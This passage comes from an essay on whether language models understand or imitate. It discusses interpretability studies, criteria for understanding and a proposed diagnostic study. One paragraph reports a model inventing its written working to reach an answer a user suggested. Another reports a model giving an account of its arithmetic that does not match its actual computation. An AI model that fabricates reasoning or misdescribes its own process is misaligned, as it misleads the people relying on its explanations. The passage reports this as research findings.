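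This evidence counts against both extreme views. The model gets its answer from heuristics that use size and final digits, which are properties of numbers. But these heuristics are a poor substitute for knowing how to add. With two-digit numbers, Claude's rough estimate has to be within 5 of a sum below 200. With two ten-digit numbers, the same method would need an estimate within 5 of a sum in the billions. A child who has learned to carry can add numbers of any length with the same few rules. Heuristics could therefore explain why a model does well on ordinary sums but fails on long ones unless it writes out the steps.

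Networks can also learn compact methods. Gilestro cites work by Nanda and colleagues on a small network that learned addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. It represented numbers as angles and combined them with identities from trigonometry such as

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b.

The researchers could follow the model during training as it moved from memorising answers to using this general procedure. They couldn't have distinguished the two stages from correct answers to sums it had already seen.

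When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked how it got 95, it replied that it had added the units, carried the one and added the tens. People usually explain addition this way, so its training data presumably contained similar explanations. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to perform a calculation through one process and to explain it through another. Here, the model calculated the answer using features that track quantities, but its explanation looks like imitation.

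Researchers asked a model for a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and mentioned that someone had already worked out the answer as 4. The model can't compute that cosine unaided. It divided 4 by 5 internally and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, its working arrived at those too. When they asked for the square root of 0.64, which the model can compute, it gave the correct answer whatever they suggested. So a model's written working can be genuine on one question and made up on another, and the two can look alike.

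### Which documents shape an answer

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues (2024) looked at training data instead of activations. They estimated how much individual documents had affected a model's answers by mathematically approximating what would have happened if a document had counted for more or less in training. They studied models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, using a sample of 2.5 billion tokens from the pretraining text.

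For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and they were largely different for each question. For three kinds of simple mathematical problem, the most influential documents usually contained neither the answers nor the results of the intermediate steps. The same documents tended to be influential for many problems of the same kind, and they often showed how to solve them with a formula or a piece of code.

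That is good evidence that the models weren't closely copying these solutions. It is weaker evidence against strong imitation, since a system that learns general patterns from worked examples should show the same influences. The sample was also only a small part of the training text, and the problems were far easier than those that separate experts from everyone else.

### A diagnosis in a textbook case

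Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku reached a medical answer. They described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain on the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes, and asked the model which one other symptom it would ask about. It chose visual disturbances, which are a warning sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication that the prompt didn't mention.

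The features for pre-eclampsia were active before the model answered, and they activated features for other symptoms of the condition. Features for gallbladder and bile-duct disorders were active at the same time. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model's most likely reply became a question about decreased appetite, which fits a bile-duct disorder. The model's original question therefore depended on its internal representation of a likely diagnosis.

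This tracing goes further than the scores of Brodeur and colleagues, which measure how often a model was right but not what its answers depended on. But it doesn't show that the model had learned how pre-eclampsia produces its symptoms. The pregnancy features contributed most to the diagnosis, followed by the blood pressure features, and a system that had learned only associations could weight them the same way. Tracing the diagnosis of a patient whose illness breaks the usual pattern would be a better test.

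Lindsey and colleagues describe the case as simple, with "textbook" symptoms. In a harder example, about a man with gradually worsening breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model produced a question about chest pain. This is a sensible question because it helps distinguish heart failure from a blocked coronary artery. But the researchers could not tell whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis.

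### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reported tests on larger sets of questions and more capable Claude models. Their method finds, for each token in the vocabulary, a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later. They calculate

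J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h),

where h stands for the activations at some layer and h_final for those at the last one. The fraction measures how much the final activations change when the earlier ones change slightly, and the average runs over a thousand texts. From J they can list the words that a set of activations disposes the model to say. They call the small part of the activations that these directions pick out the J-space.

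Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in the list at intermediate layers, though it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changes the answer to "6". On 50 two-step questions, such replacements produced the matching answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

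To check whether the direction for "ant" simply includes a bit of "6", the researchers swapped the answers instead of the animals. The animal swap took effect at earlier layers than the answer swap, which suggests that the model identified the animal first and then used it. In another test, they replaced "France" with "China" and asked for the country's capital, language or continent. The model gave the matching fact about China each time. But across countries, months, animals and numbers, the same kind of swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength.

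A model can represent something without using that representation for the task at hand. When Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, researchers could read "Spanish" from its internal representations whatever the task. After they swapped that representation for "French", the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in its language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so it used the representation to answer questions about the language but not to write in it.

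The most important result for judging exam scores came from suppressing the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues repeatedly removed its ten most active directions, except those for words the model was about to say. At the strongest setting, accuracy on questions that required two silent steps of reasoning fell almost to zero, while scores on MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions, hardly changed. An MMLU score is therefore poor evidence of multi-step reasoning. This doesn't make the model's exam answers imitation, because the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations and the rest may well represent the subject.

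In its summary for the public, Anthropic claims that Claude without its J-space still recalls simple facts but loses its "higher-order cognitive functions". The results are less clear-cut. Suppressing the J-space also badly hurt performance on TriviaQA, where a model has to produce a fact without answer options. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer immediately.

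The method also has limits. It can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two words. It doesn't show how the model connects the concepts it lists, which might include "spider", "legs" and "eight". Some lists made no sense to the researchers, and swaps of number words often failed. Hugging Face's *J-Space* discusses a small example on an open model, but the main results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, whose activations outsiders can't inspect.

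### How far the tracing reaches

None of these studies fully traces an expert-level result. The most complete evidence comes from a small model of a board game. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight into Claude 3.5 Haiku for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are selected successes, and even these leave out most of what the model was doing. Gurnee and colleagues tested larger models on dozens of questions, but a schoolchild could follow most of the questions.

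In the example closest to expert work, Sonnet 4.5 processes a protein's raw sequence, and words for the protein's biological function appear at intermediate layers. This is impressive, but it is a single readout, and the protein could have been in the model's training data.

Tracing a long proof would take far more work. Each tracing explains a single token, and the researchers say that getting the overall picture usually takes one or two hours when the method works. At that rate, a 5,000-token solution would take 5,000 to 10,000 hours, and someone would still have to explain how the steps fit together. Reasoning models are also harder to trace, because much of their work passes through the text as well as the activations. For the proofs and hard diagnoses that started the argument, the case for model-based competence still rests on outputs, together with evidence that similar models represent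 simpler subjects.

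## What would count as evidence of understanding

People can agree about a score, or about what researchers found inside a model, and still disagree about whether the model understands, because few of them say beforehand what would change their minds. Gilestro puts the question to sceptics. Suppose the progress of the past five years continues, in performance and in what researchers find inside the models, until models match or exceed human experts everywhere. At what point would a sceptic concede that this is no longer mimicry? Gilestro sets three conditions on a fair answer:

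1. It is operational, so that somebody could run it as a test with a measurable outcome. "Genuine understanding" is not such an outcome.
2. It is consistent, so that it would also count as evidence if a human or an animal met it.
3. The sceptic specifies it in advance, and changes the verdict if a model meets it.

Gilestro wrote these conditions for claims about intelligence, but they apply equally well to claims about understanding. They exclude unfair criteria but not weak ones. Reciting the periodic table could meet all three conditions but would show very little about anyone's grasp of chemistry. A useful criterion must also be one that a system without understanding would probably fail, because otherwise the likelihood ratio will be close to 1.

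### Relating words to things

If understanding means mapping words to the things they refer to, Bender and Koller's question about jumping dogs can serve as a test. A system fails if it can discuss dogs but can't pick them out in a photograph. The best-known chatbots pass simple versions of this test.

Some evidence also comes from inside the models. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a feature that researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It was active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for photographs of it, and was most strongly active only when the bridge was present in the input. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what its physical form was, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. A single internal pattern therefore linked the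 bridge's name to pictures of it and affected what the model wrote.

Some sceptics also require a history of perceiving and acting that ties each symbol to its object. This criterion is hard to apply consistently, because a person blind from birth can understand what a red traffic light means, and people understand prime numbers without ever perceiving one. A sceptic can reply that people have at least some direct contact with the world, and that the rest of their words get their meaning from it. That is reasonable, but then the sceptic should say how much contact is enough. Bender grants that models of images and text may achieve limited understanding, but nobody has specified in advance how much understanding would be sufficient.

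### Learning new skills efficiently

In 2019 François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, how much practice it had and how far the tasks differed from that practice. Each of his original ARC puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns one grid into the other, such as "blue squares fall until they hit a red one", and apply it to a new grid. A system fails if it needs far more examples or moves than people do.

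Beckmann and Queloz write that language models typically find it harder than people to discover such rules on the spot. Their claim is out of date for the original puzzles, since the ARC Prize Foundation verified a score of 97.5 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. GPT-6 Astra's results on the later games also count in the models' favour.

The ARC tests are operational and people take them too, but Chollet's definition of intelligence also takes into account a system's prior practice, which outsiders can't measure. Two systems that master a new game in 100 moves get the same score, even if one has practised on ten similar games and the other on ten million. By his definition, the one with less practice is much more intelligent.

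Efficient learning is also different from understanding. A student who needs six years to learn thermodynamics may end up understanding it as well as one who needed six months. Beckmann and Queloz make a similar distinction between crystallised understanding, which a model acquires in training and then applies, and fluid understanding, which it would need in order to find a new principle during a task. A model that did badly on ARC could still have a crystallised understanding of medicine.

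### Explaining, answering "what if" and teaching

In *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024) propose testing understanding with three kinds of question. What-questions test whether someone has the relevant information, such as the charge of the electron. Why-questions require an explanation, such as why one patient got better and another did not after the same treatment. What-if questions require working out how things would differ if the circumstances changed.

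One of their examples is a weight bouncing on a spring. Physics textbooks give the time for one bounce as

T = 2π√(m / k),

where m is the mass and k the stiffness of the spring. What happens if the spring becomes four times as stiff? The time halves, and anyone who can use the formula can say so. What happens if the spring breaks? The formula no longer applies, and a student who goes on calculating with it has not understood what it describes.

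Barman and colleagues treat understanding as an ability, whatever mechanism produces it. They point out that teachers judge students by their answers and exercises, without inspecting their brains. If a strong imitator could answer the whole range of questions, it would understand in their sense. Their benchmark therefore measures functional understanding and isn't meant to settle whether a model is an imitator.

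Another test might be whether a machine can teach. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) suggest having a machine teach a theory to a human student and a referee then question each separately. They would credit the machine with scientific understanding if the referee found their explanations equally good. Barman and colleagues object that a good teacher would fail if the student learned badly, and that a teacher and student who were equally wrong would pass. They would test the student before and after the lesson, with different questions each time, and test the teacher separately. The separate test is essential because a good textbook also raises students' scores.

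This proposal does well on consistency, since the same questions suit people and machines. It is operational once experts in each field have written the questions, but Barman and colleagues leave the pass mark open and report no model scores. They also suggest including questions that science can't answer yet and marking them after the discovery, which means there would be no answer key to leak beforehand. *SciPredict*, a set of 405 questions about the results of practical experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, comes close to testing the what-if part. A model that predicted a result correctly would still need to be asked why the experiment turned out that way.

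### Finding the right structure inside

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts connect, and they describe what each kind of connection would look like in a network:

- Conceptual understanding requires a feature that unites different descriptions of the same thing, like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge.
- State-of-the-world understanding requires links between features that encode facts, or that keep track of a changing situation, as in the Othello model.
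- Principled understanding requires a compact circuit that replaces many memorised cases with a rule, as in the small network that learned to add on a clock face.

A structure that has no effect on the model's answers would fail.

Beckmann and Queloz also consider a sceptic who compares language models to a climate model. An expert can find jet streams in a climate model's output although no variable in the program represents one, and nobody says the climate model understands jet streams. They answer that the Othello model's record of the board is easy to read and that changing it changes the moves. But changing the winds that make up a jet stream would change the climate model's forecast too. An intervention can therefore establish model-based competence, but a claim of functional understanding also requires evidence that the system can use its representation flexibly.

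Finding a circuit that reasons correctly isn't enough to show understanding either, because models use many mechanisms at once. In work that Beckmann and Queloz describe, researchers found a circuit that handled the logical form of arguments correctly. But the models were still less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were absurd, because mechanisms that respond to content outweighed the circuit. People have the same bias, but Beckmann and Queloz think people are better at noticing a shortcut and overriding it.

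This criterion is fair as additional evidence but would be unfair as a requirement, since universities award degrees without examining students' brains. To meet Gilestro's third condition, researchers would have to name the structure they expect before looking for it, but they often find a feature first and label it afterwards.

### How expert scores compare

The claim that an expert-level score is enough can be judged by the same conditions.

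| Criterion | Can somebody run it? | Would it count for a person? | Fixed in advance? | Tried on recent models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relating words to things | Yes, with pictures or actions | Yes, unless it demands direct experience of everything | Rarely | Yes, in simple forms |
| Learning efficiently | Yes, but past practice is hidden | Yes | The scoring is, but not what it would prove | Yes |
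| Explaining and answering "what if" | Yes, once experts write the questions | Yes | No agreed pass mark | Not as a full benchmark |
| Internal structure | Yes, with access to the parameters | Yes, though nobody tests people this way | Seldom | On simple tasks |
| Expert-level scores | Yes | Yes, if the person had not seen the answers | Often not | Yes |

Expert scores do fairly well here, apart from the risk that a system passes without understanding because it was trained on a vast amount of text. The other criteria are better mainly because they make this less likely. The third condition also applies to enthusiasts, so anyone who takes a high score as proof of understanding should say which failures would be evidence against it.

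### Positions between parrot and expert

Many researchers accept neither that models merely imitate nor that they understand as people do. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning*, by Hendrik Kempt and Alon Lavie, argues that models reason without understanding. On this account, a reasoning model imitates the way people think out loud, and it tries out steps and learns from its own output. This can solve problems and produce new information, so it counts as reasoning. People do something similar when they use a method they don't understand, like a pupil who divides fractions by turning the second one upside down and multiplying.

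Kempt and Lavie expect this reasoning to be brittle, because a model without common sense should make mistakes when two cases look alike but have different causes. Their position should lose support if such errors disappear.

Kempt and Lavie's account of how the models succeed is less secure. They cite Pfau and colleagues, who found that a model did a task equally well when meaningless filler tokens replaced its written reasoning, but couldn't do it without one or the other. In those cases the model must have done the useful computation in its activations, and imitating a person's train of thought can't explain that. Kempt and Lavie also deny that models have representations in a philosophically demanding sense. The Othello experiments at least show that a network can have representations in the weaker sense that model-based competence requires.

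Another intermediate position is that understanding comes in degrees. Hubert and Malfatti (2023), in *Towards Ideal Understanding*, write that it is "not an all-or-nothing matter", and Barman and colleagues would give each candidate a score. But two candidates with the same score can differ greatly in what they understand. Suppose a test has 50 what-questions, 30 why-questions and 20 what-if questions. A model that gets 50, 24 and 6 of them right scores 80, and so does a doctor who gets 35, 27 and 18. Most patients with an unusual illness would be better off with the doctor, who does better on the why- and what-if questions.

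Beckmann and Queloz avoid this problem by dividing understanding into kinds, since a model can be strong in one kind and weak in another. With this division, people can also say exactly what they are undecided about. Gilestro approves of people who accept that models have functional intelligence but withhold judgement about grounding, provided they say what evidence would settle the question for them.

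### A study that could decide a case

No existing study of diagnosis combines these criteria, but one could. It could use cases of patients who arrive at hospital feeling faint, some of whom are bleeding internally. When people lose blood, their blood pressure falls and the heart usually speeds up to compensate. Beta-blockers, a common type of heart drug, hold the pulse down, and textbooks warn doctors about this. The study could also include a case that no textbook describes, in which the patient takes a hypothetical trial drug that reverses the usual response, so that the heart slows when blood pressure falls.

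Suppose that, before anyone takes the pulse, a patient is as likely to be bleeding as not. With invented figures, a fast pulse then means something different in each case:

| Patient takes | Fast pulse if bleeding | Fast pulse if not bleeding | Chance of bleeding, given a fast pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Beta-blocker | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Invented drug | 5% | 20% | 20% |

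The study would have four parts, and doctors would take the first three under the same conditions as the model.

1. **New cases.** Researchers collect 200 unpublished records from after the end of the model's training, all with diagnoses that later tests confirmed. The candidates estimate the chance of bleeding.
2. **Altered cases.** Researchers add a beta-blocker or the invented drug to each record and adjust the pulse. The record describes what the invented drug does to the reflex but doesn't mention bleeding. Physiologists agree beforehand on whether the pulse should raise or lower the estimate.
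3. **Explanations.** Candidates say why they gave their answer and what would change it. Examiners then make those changes and check whether the new answers match what the candidates said.
4. **An internal intervention.** Using half of the cases, researchers look for a pattern of activity that encodes blood loss. In the other half, they switch it on for patients who aren't bleeding and ask the model to predict the pulse.

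In the last part, a model that represents blood loss and its effects should predict a faster pulse for patients on no drug and a slower pulse for patients on the invented drug. If the pattern only promotes words that usually accompany bleeding, the predicted pulse should rise in both groups. To check the role of memory, researchers could also use a method that Beckmann and Queloz describe. Merullo and colleagues removed parts of a model that support word-for-word recitation, and its logical reasoning largely survived.

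| Part of the study | Near-copying | Strong imitation | Model-based competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cases | Poor, unless a close match was in the training data | As good as the doctors or better | As good as the doctors or better |
| Beta-blocker added | Often repeats the answer to the original case | Correct, because textbooks cover it | Correct |
| Invented drug added | Repeats the answer to the original case | Much worse, with a far larger drop than the doctors' | A drop about as large as the doctors' |
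| Explanations and changes | Stock explanations that don't fit the altered case | Fluent explanations, but answers to unfamiliar changes don't fit together | Answers to changes fit together, though the account of how it reached them may be wrong |
| Blood loss switched on inside | No orderly effect | Faster pulse predicted with either drug status | Faster pulse with no drug, slower with the invented one |
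| Recitation removed | Collapses | Mostly survives | Mostly survives |

Ordinary new cases don't distinguish strong imitation from model-based competence, so the existing hospital studies leave the question open. Most of the evidence that could distinguish them comes from the tests with the invented drug and the intervention.

With 200 cases, chance gives each score a standard error of at most

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 3.5 points.

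Comparing the model's drop with the doctors' drop uses four scores, so its standard error is at most about 7 points. If the model's score fell 30 points more than the doctors' did, chance would be a poor explanation.

Before the study, both sides would agree on how to interpret the results. For example, an extra drop of over 30 points might count as evidence for strong imitation. An extra drop of less than 10, together with an intervention that works in four-fifths of the cases, might count as evidence for model-based competence. Anything in between would leave the question open. A mixed result is quite likely because models use many mechanisms at once, and the researchers should then report how the model handled each case.

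Patterns that track blood loss, the reflex and the drug's effect on that reflex would amount to model-based competence, although a defender of strong imitation could still attribute a clear success to very general patterns.

The study would be hard to run on the best models because their developers control access to the parameters. Even if a model had a readable pattern for blood loss, researchers might not find it. The study would also test only a small part of medicine. To test for understanding as mapping too, researchers could check whether an ultrasound image of blood in the abdomen activates the same pattern as the written word "haemorrhage".

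### Disputes the study would not touch

A model that passed every part of the study would still not be answerable for its diagnoses. Whether a hospital, a developer or a doctor should be liable for a mistake is a question for law and ethics. Human understanding would also still be necessary. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that somebody has to check whether AI systems are reliable and pursue the right aims, and that this check can't rest wholly on the systems themselves. Until there is an independent way to confirm both, people need to understand the work well enough to challenge and reject it. The same reasoning applies to a hospital that relies on a model's diagnoses.

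The study would measure what a system can do and what its answers depend on. Neither result would establish whether the system is conscious, in the sense that there is something it is like to be that system. Searle would deny that the model understands even if it predicted every pulse correctly. Barman and colleagues disagree with him about what understanding is, and hold that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

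Gilestro's probability argument identifies a further kind of dispute that no study could settle. Suppose someone says that real understanding requires an extra property, E, and that a system with E would behave in the same way and have the same internal workings as a system without it. Then

P(results | E) = P(results | no E)

for every possible set of results, and the likelihood ratio is always 1. Gilestro does not object to unobservable properties as such, since physicists accept electrons on the strength of their effects. Anyone who believes in E can make it a subject for research by naming one result that would be more likely with it than without it.
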